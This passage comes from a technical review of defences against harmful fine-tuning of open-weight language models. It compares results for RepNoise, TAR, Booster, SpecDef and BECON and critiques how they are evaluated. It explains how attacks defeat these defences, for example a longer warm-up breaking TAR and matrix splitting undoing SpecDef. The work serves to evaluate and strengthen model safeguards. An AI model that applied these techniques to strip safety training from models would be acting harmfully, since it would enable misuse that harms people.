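Huang and colleagues included RepNoise in their tests of Booster. On the default mixture, RepNoise had a harmful score of 32.1, compared with 33.7 for ordinary safety training, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On Qwen2-7B, RepNoise did worse than ordinary safety training, scoring 33.9 to its 25.5.

So RepNoise, which had resisted 10,000 harmful examples, gave almost no protection against 100 mixed with 900 film reviews. If the mixing were the cause, the mixture would have to be the harder attack, but *CTRAP* found the reverse when the number of updates was equal. The amount of harmful training doesn't explain the result either, because twenty passes over 100 harmful examples make 2,000 uses, which is within the range RepNoise had withstood.

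The starting model is a better explanation. Huang and colleagues began with the base version of Llama2-7B, which has no safety training, and Rosati and colleagues had themselves found that RepNoise works poorly on that model. It lowered the base model's harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack. But after training on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest of their main learning rates, the defended model reached 0.63 and the undefended one 0.71. With 1,000 examples at the highest rate, the scores were 0.73 and 0.74. RepNoise seems to be much better at preserving a model's existing refusals than at creating new ones.

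LoRA may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues used it for both safety training and fine-tuning, while *Representation Noising* mentions it only for a rival defence. RepNoise depends on changes deep in the network, and it gave no protection when the researchers froze the first ten layers while building the defence. LoRA's small added matrices might not change those layers enough, but neither paper tests this.

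RepNoise is also delicate enough that it could easily fail when reimplemented in someone else's setup. Huang and colleagues used the published values of α and β, but their common setup trains each defence for 20 passes. Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise for one pass and found that a second pass raised harmfulness after their strongest main attack from 0.12 to 0.78. They also report that its success varies with the random seed and learning rate.

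*CTRAP*'s version of RepNoise, also built with LoRA, did somewhat better on Llama2-7B. On mixed data, its average harmful score was 14.8, compared with 22.7 for ordinary safety training. On purely harmful data, the scores were 29.7 and 34.2. The averages for the two kinds of data cover different numbers of harmful examples, but they don't suggest that mixtures are especially hard for RepNoise.

The score of 32.1 therefore suggests that adding RepNoise would waste computation for a provider that plans to build its safety training the way Huang and colleagues did. It is weak evidence of how RepNoise performs when a publisher applies it to a finished chat model. To isolate the effect of mixing, a researcher would need to build one RepNoise model from Llama-2-7b-chat with the original settings, then attack some copies with mixed data and others with purely harmful data for the same number of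 updates.

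## Does it matter who sets the optimizer and schedule?

The standard recipe fine-tunes the model with AdamW at a learning rate of 1e-5. In their survey, Huang and colleagues justify this rate on the grounds that the model learned the benign task well and fine-tuning did not greatly raise the harmful score. They consider it preferable for a mainstream provider, which is fair because a provider wants its customers' models to work and has no reason to train harder than the task requires.

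Someone who wants harmful answers would instead use the same measurements to pick a higher learning rate. The recipe's learning rate already gives some protection, and the test measures what a defence adds to that protection.

A learning rate of 1e-5 is especially low for LoRA. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with LoRA at rates from 1e-4 to 1e-3 in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. The undefended model took 580 steps to reach their target score at the lowest rate and 193 at the highest. Booster's safety training, which also uses LoRA, runs at 5e-4. So the recipe's 2,000 updates amount to less training than the same number of updates at these higher rates.

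The learning rate can also change which defence looks best. *Representation Noising* compares RepNoise with Security Vectors, a fine-tuning-stage defence in which the defender trains a LoRA adapter on harmful data, then attaches it, frozen, during the customer's fine-tuning. The two defences did about equally well against an attack with 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 3e-5. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 with Security Vectors and 0.08 with RepNoise. At 8e-5, it was 0.52 with Security Vectors and 0.11 with RepNoise.

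### A wider set of attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) tests its defence against many different training loops. The attacker has the weights and can fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, but has only a small fraction of the compute needed to train the model from scratch.

Their main experiments concern dangerous knowledge rather than refusals. They tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested whether fine-tuning could bring it back. They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a four-option multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in neighbouring subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

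Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), has two stages. The first pushes the model's internal representations of the restricted subject towards random directions, much as RepNoise does. This stage by itself lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back up to 61.6% on average.

The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks. If *a*(θ) is the weights after attack *a*, the objective is

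$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when the attacked model still assigns almost equal probability to every possible next token in text about the restricted subject. The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Like Booster, TAR saves computation by treating the attack's total change to the weights as fixed, but it simulates 64 steps rather than Booster's one.

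Tamirisa and colleagues also tried a version that simply raised the attacker's loss. The loss exploded in the first few simulated steps, then fell and stayed low. Rewarding evenly spread predictions instead kept the loss high through all 64 steps.

TAR's developers first tested it against up to 28 attacks. The revised paper lists 26 for biosecurity, and the table compares these with the attacks used in TAR training.

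| Setting | Simulated while building the defence | Used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 64 | 500 (1,000 or 5,000 in the first version) |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW, a variant called Schedule-Free AdamW, Adadelta, and gradient descent with momentum |
| Learning rate | 2e-5 and 4e-5 | 2e-6, 2e-5 and 4e-5 |
| Schedule (how the rate changes over time) | Constant | Constant, 30 steps of warm-up, or periodic restarts |
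| Batch size | 64 | 32, 64 and 128 |
| Data | Restricted biology, sometimes after ordinary text | Restricted biology, ordinary biology, both in sequence, and a restricted dataset that TAR had not seen |
| Weights trained | All | All, or LoRA |

This imitates an open-weight attacker far better than a single fixed run does, but it covers a narrower range of attacks than it appears to. None of the test attacks uses a higher learning rate than the simulated ones, and changing the optimizer without adjusting the learning rate may produce a weak attack. Adadelta normally runs with a learning rate near 1, so its two attacks, at 2e-5 and 4e-5, may hardly have trained the model.

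In the first version, the model defended with TAR averaged 31.3% accuracy on the biosecurity questions after the attacks, compared with 57% to 60% for four other defences and 70.5% for the undefended model. The revised average was 35.2%. Before any attack, TAR had already lowered accuracy on general knowledge outside the restricted subject from 67.3% to 54.9%.

TAR did much less to preserve refusals, which the standard recipe measures. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to bypass refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with the ordinary model. Before any attack, TAR raised the success rate of these prompts from 14.7% to 31.4%.

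Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in TAR, including that LoRA attacks broke it, although they expected to be able to fix this. They had already fixed a different weakness by adding one more kind of attack to the simulations, which lowered accuracy after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. The size of the improvement suggests that TAR protects best against the kinds of attack included in the simulations.

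They also found that when TAR withstood an attack, the model lost general ability. The same loss affects an honest user whose data happens to include some restricted text, but fine-tuning on clean economics text worked normally. TAR covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they expected determined attackers to get past it eventually.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR in December 2024, using the models the original researchers had released. They used only attacks that each defence was meant to withstand, but changed small details of the training.

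The first detail was the order of the examples. RepNoise's original code never shuffled its data, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times with different random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). At learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most harmful of the five RepNoise models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

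TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three 1,000-step attacks from the TAR paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. They ran each attack with five seeds, and the best run of every attack passed 60%. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported real results, but from seeds that happened to favour the defence.

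An attacker can repeat a run, check the result and keep the best model. If one run succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

An attack that works one time in five succeeds at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. A publisher of weights should therefore care about the worst run, since an attacker who has the weights can keep trying. A provider that trains each customer's model once should care about the average run, which defence papers usually report when they use several seeds.

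Qi and colleagues then replaced each team's training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the same data and main settings. Attacks on both defences became more reliable, and RepNoise was about as vulnerable as the undefended model.

One likely reason is that RepNoise's attack code mistakenly calculated the loss on every token, including the padding that makes all examples in a batch the same length. Part of each update therefore trained the model to predict padding, which probably weakened the attack. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence. When they repeated the experiment with separate datasets, RepNoise still gave no significant protection.

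### Why warm-up broke TAR

The learning-rate schedule made a large difference for TAR. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate over 30 steps and then held it constant, and it succeeded on only some seeds. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. This version worked consistently, with the same optimizer, peak learning rate and number of steps, and almost no additional computation.

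With a warm-up of *W* steps, the learning rate at step *t* is

$$\eta_t=\eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{W}\qquad (t\le W)$$

The learning rates over the first ten steps sum to 10 η_max with no warm-up, about 1.8 η_max with a 30-step warm-up and 0.55 η_max with a 100-step warm-up. A longer warm-up therefore makes the earliest updates much smaller.

TAR disrupted fine-tuning mainly during those early updates. When Qi and colleagues plotted the original attacks, they found very large gradients in the first few steps and a sudden jump in the loss. They suspect that the large gradients caused damaging updates, which would explain why raising the learning rate more slowly defeats the defence. With the longer warm-up, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

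The size of the gradients can't be the whole explanation, because AdamW rescales them. But AdamW does this using a running average of past squared gradients, so a few huge gradients at the start could make later updates too small for hundreds of steps. Either way, the protection depended on the attacker starting at the full learning rate. Many people use warm-up without thinking about safety, so an attacker could break TAR without knowing the model had it.

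Qi and colleagues also largely restored a TAR model's accuracy on the restricted questions by fine-tuning it only on ordinary biology text, which TAR was supposed to leave alone. RepNoise lost much of its protection after 25 passes through 100 examples with no harmful content. Neither training set contained the material that the defences were meant to remove, so the models must have kept much of it.

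Even the format of the test question affected the result. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, partly because it failed to put the answer letter first. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and read the answer from the model's full reply, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

A second TAR model fixed this but did much worse on harmless biology questions, often answering with gibberish. Both TAR models had also lost a lot of general ability. On school arithmetic problems, the first scored 1.5% and the second 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, on which the damage was much smaller.

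### TAR's developers respond

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the chat-format problem to the examples meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which contained a significant amount of the restricted material. They trained the second model on a cleaned set.

They also confirmed that the order of the examples mattered and found a cause in their software. A Hugging Face component had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks used only orders that had also appeared in the simulated attacks TAR was trained against.

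After correcting this, they found that results at 1,000 steps varied between seeds, but the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in nearly all their attacks. They changed the tests to 500 steps and averaged each attack over three seeds.

The correction makes the claim more accurate but much narrower. An attacker can keep training past step 500, and an average over seeds still doesn't show the best run. The revised list of attacks also omits the 100-step warm-up that Qi and colleagues found very effective.

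Averaging across different attacks causes a similar problem. In the first version's biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same data with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Suppose a defence holds accuracy at 25% in 26 attacks and fails completely in the other two, at 70.5%. The average is

$$\frac{26\times 25+2\times 70.5}{28}\approx 28.3\%$$

That looks like a nearly perfect defence, but the attacker only needs one of the two attacks that worked.

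### What one fixed schedule leaves out

RepNoise and TAR failed after changes smaller than the gap between the standard recipe and a real open-weight attack. The recipe normally uses one optimizer, one learning rate and one schedule, and often one seed. A low harmful score under those settings doesn't show whether the defence is generally strong or just happens to work there.

Researchers also tend to tune a defence using the test it will have to pass. TAR's seed problem was an accidental and extreme case, since it trained against the same data orders that appeared in the test. Choosing Booster's step size and penalty by their effect on the harmful score after the usual 2,000 updates would be a milder form of the same thing. This is good engineering for a provider, because its customers will get those 2,000 updates, but a publisher can't expect attackers to use the same settings.

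A wider search would not take much compute for models of this size. Testing five learning rates and three schedules with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, using five seeds for each combination, would take 150 runs. Booster's timings give six minutes for one LoRA run, so at that rate the search would take about 15 hours, plus the extra time for full fine-tuning and for grading the answers.

Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, using well-tested training code, and designing attacks after studying the defence. For example, they got the idea for the longer warm-up directly from the loss curves, and a blind search over settings might have missed it.

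### Can a defence make training slow?

Many alignment-stage defences try to make harmful fine-tuning take longer. Whether they can depends partly on how freely the attacker can choose the learning rate. Booster and similar methods shrink the gradient of the harmful loss. On purely harmful data, if that gradient becomes a tenth as long, each plain gradient step lowers the harmful loss a hundredth as much at the same learning rate. A customer whose provider fixes the rate has to accept the slower training, but someone with the weights can raise the rate a hundredfold or use an optimizer such as AdamW that rescales the gradients automatically.

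The curvature of the loss limits how far the attacker can raise the learning rate. Plain gradient descent generally becomes unstable when the rate is above about 2/*L*, where *L* is the largest curvature. If a defender flattens the loss in a way that also lowers its curvature, the attacker can take larger steps. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues (2026) argue that simply reducing curvature is unlikely to work.

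They tried the opposite, making the curvature so large that any useful learning rate causes training to fail. For a smooth convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the minimum after *k* steps, where

$$k\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

Here θ₀ denotes the starting weights and θ\* the weights at the minimum. Raising *L* a hundredfold makes the guaranteed number of steps about ten times larger. A language model's loss isn't convex, so this is only a guide.

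Their method, SpecDef, changes a few of the model's weight matrices. Each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones by a factor α and inserts a layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. The model's answers stay practically the same, but the loss curves far more sharply. The change takes seconds and requires no training.

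Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which another method had removed biosecurity knowledge. With α = 10,000, attacks at all five learning rates they tried ruined the model within about ten steps, meaning that its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled. Attacks with Muon, a newer optimizer that adapts to the shape of the loss, did better but also failed once α reached 100,000.

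Setting α too small can help the attacker. In a test with harmful questions from BeaverTails at a learning rate of 1e-6, the undefended model took 293 steps to exceed a harmfulness of 0.6. With α = 1,000, the average was 33 steps, although the attack ruined the model in at least one of the three runs. The larger gradients sped up training without always making it unstable.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef itself gives little security against an informed attacker. The inserted layer exactly cancels the stretching, so someone who notices this can combine the two layers and recover the original matrix.

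They also proved a more general limit. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, a defender can increase curvature without bound only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker can then undo the increase by splitting each matrix into several milder ones. If *M* is the largest singular value in a network of *n* layers, the attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers. For example, if *M* is 10,000, then *k* = 4 reduces it to 10. If the defender raises *M* to a million, the attacker needs only *k* = 6 for the same result. The defender has to multiply *M* by ten each time to make the attacker increase *k* by one.

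The attack makes the model several times larger and requires the attacker to recognise the defence, so SpecDef might still be useful against accidental damage or unskilled misuse. The theorem also doesn't rule out defences that work without slowing training, such as never teaching the model the dangerous material. But even a thorough search over learning rates isn't a sufficient test of a defence that slows training through curvature, because the attacker can change the network before training starts.

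### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Rosati and colleagues also measured how quickly fine-tuning could restore biosecurity knowledge in versions of Llama-3.1-8B protected by earlier defences. The table gives the number of steps needed to pass 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions, averaged over three seeds.

| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 93 | Not within 510 | Not within 510 |
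| 5e-6 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 1e-5 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 3e-5 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, 1e-6, TAR looks very strong, with accuracy still at 30.7% after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it fails in about a quarter as many steps. A researcher who tested only at 1e-6 could accurately report that TAR resists at least 500 steps of fine-tuning, but a publisher who relied on that number would be badly misled.

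TAR slowed the attack at every learning rate tested. At 1e-5, the attack took about three times as many steps as on the undefended model, partly because the undefended model started at 48% accuracy and the TAR model at 29%.

The number of steps that TAR can plausibly be said to resist has fallen with each examination. The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues showed that TAR could fail within 1,000 if the examples came in a different order, and Tamirisa and colleagues then reported consistent results for 500. The 2026 tests overcame the defence in only 66 steps at two of the five learning rates. These tests used a different base model, so they don't exactly repeat the original ones, but a defence that depends on one particular base model would be of little use to other publishers.

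RepNoise's record is similar. Its original tests used up to 10,000 harmful examples in batches of four, or 2,500 updates. In the 2026 tests, it lasted between 30 and 40 steps at every learning rate above the lowest. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the original tests measured answers to harmful questions and the 2026 tests measured the recovery of knowledge. But Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise and TAR also failed against harmful fine-tuning. Domenic Rosati led the work on both RepNoise and the 2026 paper, so RepNoise's failure can't be blamed on a rival team running it badly.

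## The same defences tested under both kinds of attack

Testing the same defence under both kinds of attack is the most direct way to learn whether its success under one carries over to the other. Two papers from 2026 come close to this. One tests the same defences against a weak attack and a strong one, and the other tests its defences in a simulated fine-tuning service and again as released weights. In both papers, most of the benefit measured under the milder attack disappears under the harsher one. Differences between defences sometimes persist under the harsher attack, but only when they are large.

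### A search in place of a single run

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for tamper resistance. The attacker has the weights and wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

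For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they ran 40 trials with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. It could choose a learning rate between 1e-6 and 1e-3, 16 to 1,024 updates, a constant or falling learning rate, one of three prompt formats and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. Each malicious attack used 1,350 examples, all harmful. With 16 examples per update, the longest runs went through this data about 12 times.

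The worst of 40 trials is only a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve, but a much tighter one than the standard recipe's single run.

The search uses only AdamW and doesn't vary the warm-up, the setting Qi and colleagues changed to break TAR. Hossain and colleagues also tested two other optimizers, and the strongest attacks still used AdamW. But they ran that check on an undefended model, so it couldn't show whether a defence fails against a particular optimizer. TAR may therefore be somewhat less robust than its results in this benchmark suggest.

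StrongREJECT, the benchmark's measure of harm, gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores more if it is specific and convincing. The recipe's harmful score instead counts every unsafe answer equally. StrongREJECT scores depend on the grader. After the malicious attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 0.76 when a smaller model did.

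### Why general ability replaces fine-tune accuracy

Fine-tune accuracy shows whether a customer gets a working product. Someone attacking downloaded weights has no customer and usually no benign task, but does need a model that still knows things. Hossain and colleagues therefore discard any trial that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, by more than 10% of its starting value. A model that starts at 45% has to stay at or above 40.5%. They then report the most harmful of the remaining trials:

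$$\max_{a}\ \text{SR}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(a)\ \ge\ 0.9\,U_0$$

Here SR(*a*) is the average StrongREJECT score after attack *a*, *U*(*a*) is the MMLU-Pro score after it, and *U*₀ is the score before it.

Without this limit, the search can pick a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer answer them well. StrongREJECT rewards answers that sound specific and convincing, which a model can give while getting the facts wrong. When the researchers removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. They doubt such a model would be much practical help.

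MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for general ability. When an attack lowered it by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. The limit on the MMLU-Pro drop is only approximate, because the researchers used 560 questions, which gives a score of 45% a standard error of about two points, nearly half the permitted drop. Optuna optimises for harmfulness alone, and the researchers apply the limit afterwards, so the search can waste trials on settings that ruin the model.

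The limit applies to the model the attacker starts with. If a defence has already badly damaged the model, the attacker only has to preserve the capability that remains, so a publisher also needs to check the MMLU-Pro score before the attack.

### Seven defences rebuilt

At least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score of each of the 21 models above 0.74 within the limit, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had already defended and released. In smaller searches on two larger models, the score reached 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so larger models don't seem to be more resistant.

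Hossain and colleagues then reimplemented seven alignment-stage defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings from the original papers. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score across the malicious attacks. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.85.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Penalises the progress made by one simulated harmful step | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
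| CRL | Pulls the internal representations of harmful requests together, so that the model can't answer them in detail | Same |
| RSN-Tune | Retrains neurons that respond to harmful requests | Same |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Same |
| TAR | Trains against a longer simulated attack | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two models |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into text the model finds more predictable | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, which had already lost most of their general ability |
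| T-Vaccine | Applies Vaccine's disturbances to selected layers only | Same as CTRL |

Before any attack, CTRL and T-Vaccine lowered the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, below the 0.10 expected from random guessing among ten options. The models often copied an answer from the worked examples in the prompt. CTRL's data rewriting probably did not cause the drop, because ordinary training on the same mixture without the rewriting did just as badly. T-Vaccine's model also refused too many harmless questions.

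The T-Vaccine result is close to a direct comparison of the two kinds of test, although the base models differ. To check their code, Hossain and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original T-Vaccine paper, in which 10% of the fine-tuning data is harmful. On Llama-2-7B, their version gave harmful answers 7% of the time and reached 91.2% accuracy on the customer's task, both excellent by the recipe's standards. The same code produced Llama-3 models that could barely answer a multiple-choice question, and the attacks still made them harmful. Fine-tune accuracy is measured after the model has trained on the task, so it can be high even when the released model is nearly useless for anything else.

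Bad reimplementations could also make defences look weak, and at least one of the seven reimplementations is doubtful. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from RSN-Tune even in a milder test, though they found none with the original code either. The Booster code does work, as it cut the StrongREJECT score after a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03.

### A weak attack and a strong one

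Several of these defences, including Booster, were designed to resist weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data, and used it to tune two of the defences for each of the three models.

They first ran 40 trials to find the most damaging version of the weak attack on the undefended model. They then tried 30 settings of the defence against that attack and kept the one that left the model least harmful. Finally, they searched for the most damaging weak and strong attacks on the model with that defence. This last step makes the test more demanding than the standard recipe, because even the weak attack is tuned against the finished defence.

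Tuned Booster cut the score under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The other defence, TAR-V, is a simplified TAR that simulates one harmful step instead of 64. Tuning it cut the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22.

Under the strong attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning. Undefended models of this size scored 0.86 to 0.90 under the worst of the nine attacks, so no configuration can have lowered the score by more than about 0.08. On Qwen3-8B, the score dropped by 0.49 under the weak attack but by less than a fifth as much under the strong one.

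The table shows that the weak attack differs from the standard recipe. For both of Hossain and colleagues' attacks, the counts of harmful examples are based on an assumed 16 examples per update.

| | Weak attack | Standard recipe, as in *Booster* | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | At most 64 | 2,000 | Up to 1,024 |
| Harmful share of the data | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Harmful examples used, counting repeats | About 20 | 2,000 | Up to about 16,000 |
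| Learning rate | The most damaging one found | 1e-5 | The most damaging one found |
| Does the attack adapt to the defence? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measure of harm | StrongREJECT | Share of unsafe answers | StrongREJECT |
| Other measure | MMLU-Pro | Accuracy on the customer's task | MMLU-Pro |

The recipe includes far more harmful training than the weak attack, but its learning rate is low and fixed. Its strength is probably between that of the two attacks, though nobody has run all three on the same model. The paired test also changes the harmful share and the length of training together, so it can't show which of them defeated the defences.

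Tuning also reduced the loss of ability caused by the defences in five of the six combinations of defence and model. With its published settings, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 points before any attack, and tuning reduced this to 8. A provider that expects only mild attacks has good reason to tune a defence this way on its own model. For a publisher, the same tuning gives a better released model but hardly any more resistance to a determined attacker.

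### BECON as a service defence and in released weights

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* introduces a defence called BECON and tests it in both settings. Like Booster, BECON aims to make the harmful loss nearly flat at the released weights. It also aims to make that loss steeply curved in some directions and almost straight in others. This slows gradient descent, because a step small enough for the steeply curved directions makes little progress in the rest.

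The condition number κ = σ_max/σ_min measures how awkward the shape is, where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures. Computing these for a language model would take far too much work, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient, ‖*g*ₖ‖², as a rough substitute for curvature. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\|g_k\|^2-\lambda_3\max_k\|g_k\|^2$$

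The first term trains the model to refuse. The second, the flattening term, resembles Booster's penalty, with extra weight on the harmful examples that respond most to a simulated step. The last two, the curvature terms, push the smallest group gradient down and the largest one up. The second and last terms partly conflict, since the second shrinks harmful gradients and the last rewards a large one. Even so, flattening and curvature worked better together than either did alone. In the service test on arithmetic problems, the harmful score was 23.9 with ordinary safety training, 20.1 with only the curvature terms added, 10.4 with only the flattening term and 3.7 with both.

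That service test follows the standard recipe on Llama-2-7B, with 1,000 examples, a harmful ratio of 0.2 and three random seeds. Across three models and three customer tasks, BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of nine cases. It also did well when BeaverTails was replaced by the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. With a harmful ratio of 0.1 and film reviews as the customer's task, its harmful score was 2.7, compared with 15.8 for ordinary safety training.

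The open-weight attacks fine-tune the model with LoRA and AdamW on harmful examples alone. The researchers varied the number of epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, then varied the learning rate, apparently at five epochs. The main comparison is with RepNoise and TAR, and an appendix adds Vaccine and Booster. All the scores below are for Llama-2-7B, and the harmful-only rows come from a single seed.

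| Attack | Vaccine | Booster | BECON | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, 20% harmful, 1e-5, 20 epochs | 23.6 | 9.1 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Harmful only, 1e-5, 5 epochs | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 42.6 |
| Harmful only, 1e-5, 20 epochs | 30.0 | 24.3 | 27.5 | 15.7 | 54.5 |
| Harmful only, 1e-5, 100 epochs | 59.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Harmful only, 5e-5, 5 epochs | 35.6 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 9.6 | 56.1 |
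| Harmful only, 1e-3, 5 epochs | 57.8 | 56.2 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 54.9 |

The first and third rows use the same learning rate and number of epochs, so they differ mainly in the data. Without the arithmetic problems, BECON's score rises from 3.7 to 27.5 and Booster's from 9.1 to 24.3. An attacker who also trains for longer, or raises the learning rate, gets harmful answers to about half of the test questions whichever defence is in place.

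But training only on harmful data isn't always a harder test. If those runs also used 1,000 examples, five epochs would mean 5,000 uses of harmful examples, compared with 4,000 in the service test. Yet Vaccine, Booster and BECON all have lower harmfulness scores than in the service test, probably because the model is updated only about a quarter as many times. Reporting this row as an open-weight result could make all three defences look excellent.

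The table has no undefended model for the harmful-only attacks, so it can't show how much any defence helps against them. But under the two strongest attacks shown, all five defences finish between 51.9 and 59.4. TAR reaches 54.5 after 20 epochs and stays about there until 100, which looks like a ceiling for this model and classifier. If an undefended model would also end up near that ceiling, the defences add very little protection at that point. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

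They also tested full fine-tuning, where BECON's harmful score stayed below 6. That attack used 100 examples for up to five epochs at learning rates no higher than 1e-5, so it made at most about 35 updates. This is too mild to support their conclusion that BECON remains robust when the attacker changes every weight. They also report no measure of general ability after the open-weight attacks, so some of the most harmful models may no longer be much use to an attacker.

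### Does the ranking carry over?

Three defences appear in both settings. In the service test on Llama-2-7B, BECON ranks first, Booster second and Vaccine last for all three customer tasks.

The harmful-only test has 11 combinations of learning rate and epochs. In ten of them, Vaccine is still the worst of the three defences, but BECON beats Booster in only five and loses to it in the other six. BECON tends to do better when the attacker raises the learning rate, and Booster when the attacker trains for longer. So BECON's lead over Booster in the service test doesn't show which of the two a publisher should choose.

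Even where the defences rank in the same order under both kinds of attack, the gaps between them are smaller under harmful-only attacks. In the service test, Vaccine's harmful score was 14.5 points above Booster's on arithmetic problems and 29.9 points above on film reviews. Under harmful-only attacks, that gap was never more than 7.7 points, and BECON and Booster were never more than 3.2 points apart. The test has 699 questions, so a score near 50 has a margin of error of almost four points from the choice of questions alone.

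The choice of random seed adds more uncertainty. RepNoise beat BECON in four of the harmful-only settings, but the researchers repeated only two of those with three seeds.

| Attack | RepNoise, three seeds | BECON, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-5, 20 epochs | 15.7, 44.4, 36.9 | 27.5, 24.6, 24.6 |
| 5e-5, 5 epochs | 9.6, 46.2, 42.2 | 34.3, 33.1, 32.9 |

In both repeated settings, RepNoise won only with the first seed, the one used in the main results. Its average over the three seeds is worse than BECON's in the first setting (32.3 compared with 25.6) and about the same in the second (32.7 and 33.4). BECON is clearly ahead on the worst runs, which matter most to a publisher if the variation comes from the attack and not from building the defence. The researchers didn't repeat the Booster or Vaccine runs, so the order of BECON and Booster remains uncertain.

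*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* describes BECON as the only defence among the best three in every harmful-only setting. That is true, but ranking third out of five is not a demanding standard, and Booster nearly met it too. RepNoise and TAR did worst under the mildest attacks, although they are the two defences designed for open weights. Both started from a base model without refusals, where RepNoise was already known to work poorly, so their results may reflect the setup more than the defences.

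*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests several defences on Qwen2.5-1.5B against attackers who fine-tune all the weights. It combines three attack datasets with three sets of test questions, giving nine scores for each defence. Booster beats Vaccine on all nine, which matches the recipe's ranking, but neither defence gives consistent protection. Ordinary safety training does better than Booster on six of the nine scores, and Vaccine never beats ordinary safety training. TAR is the worst on all nine.

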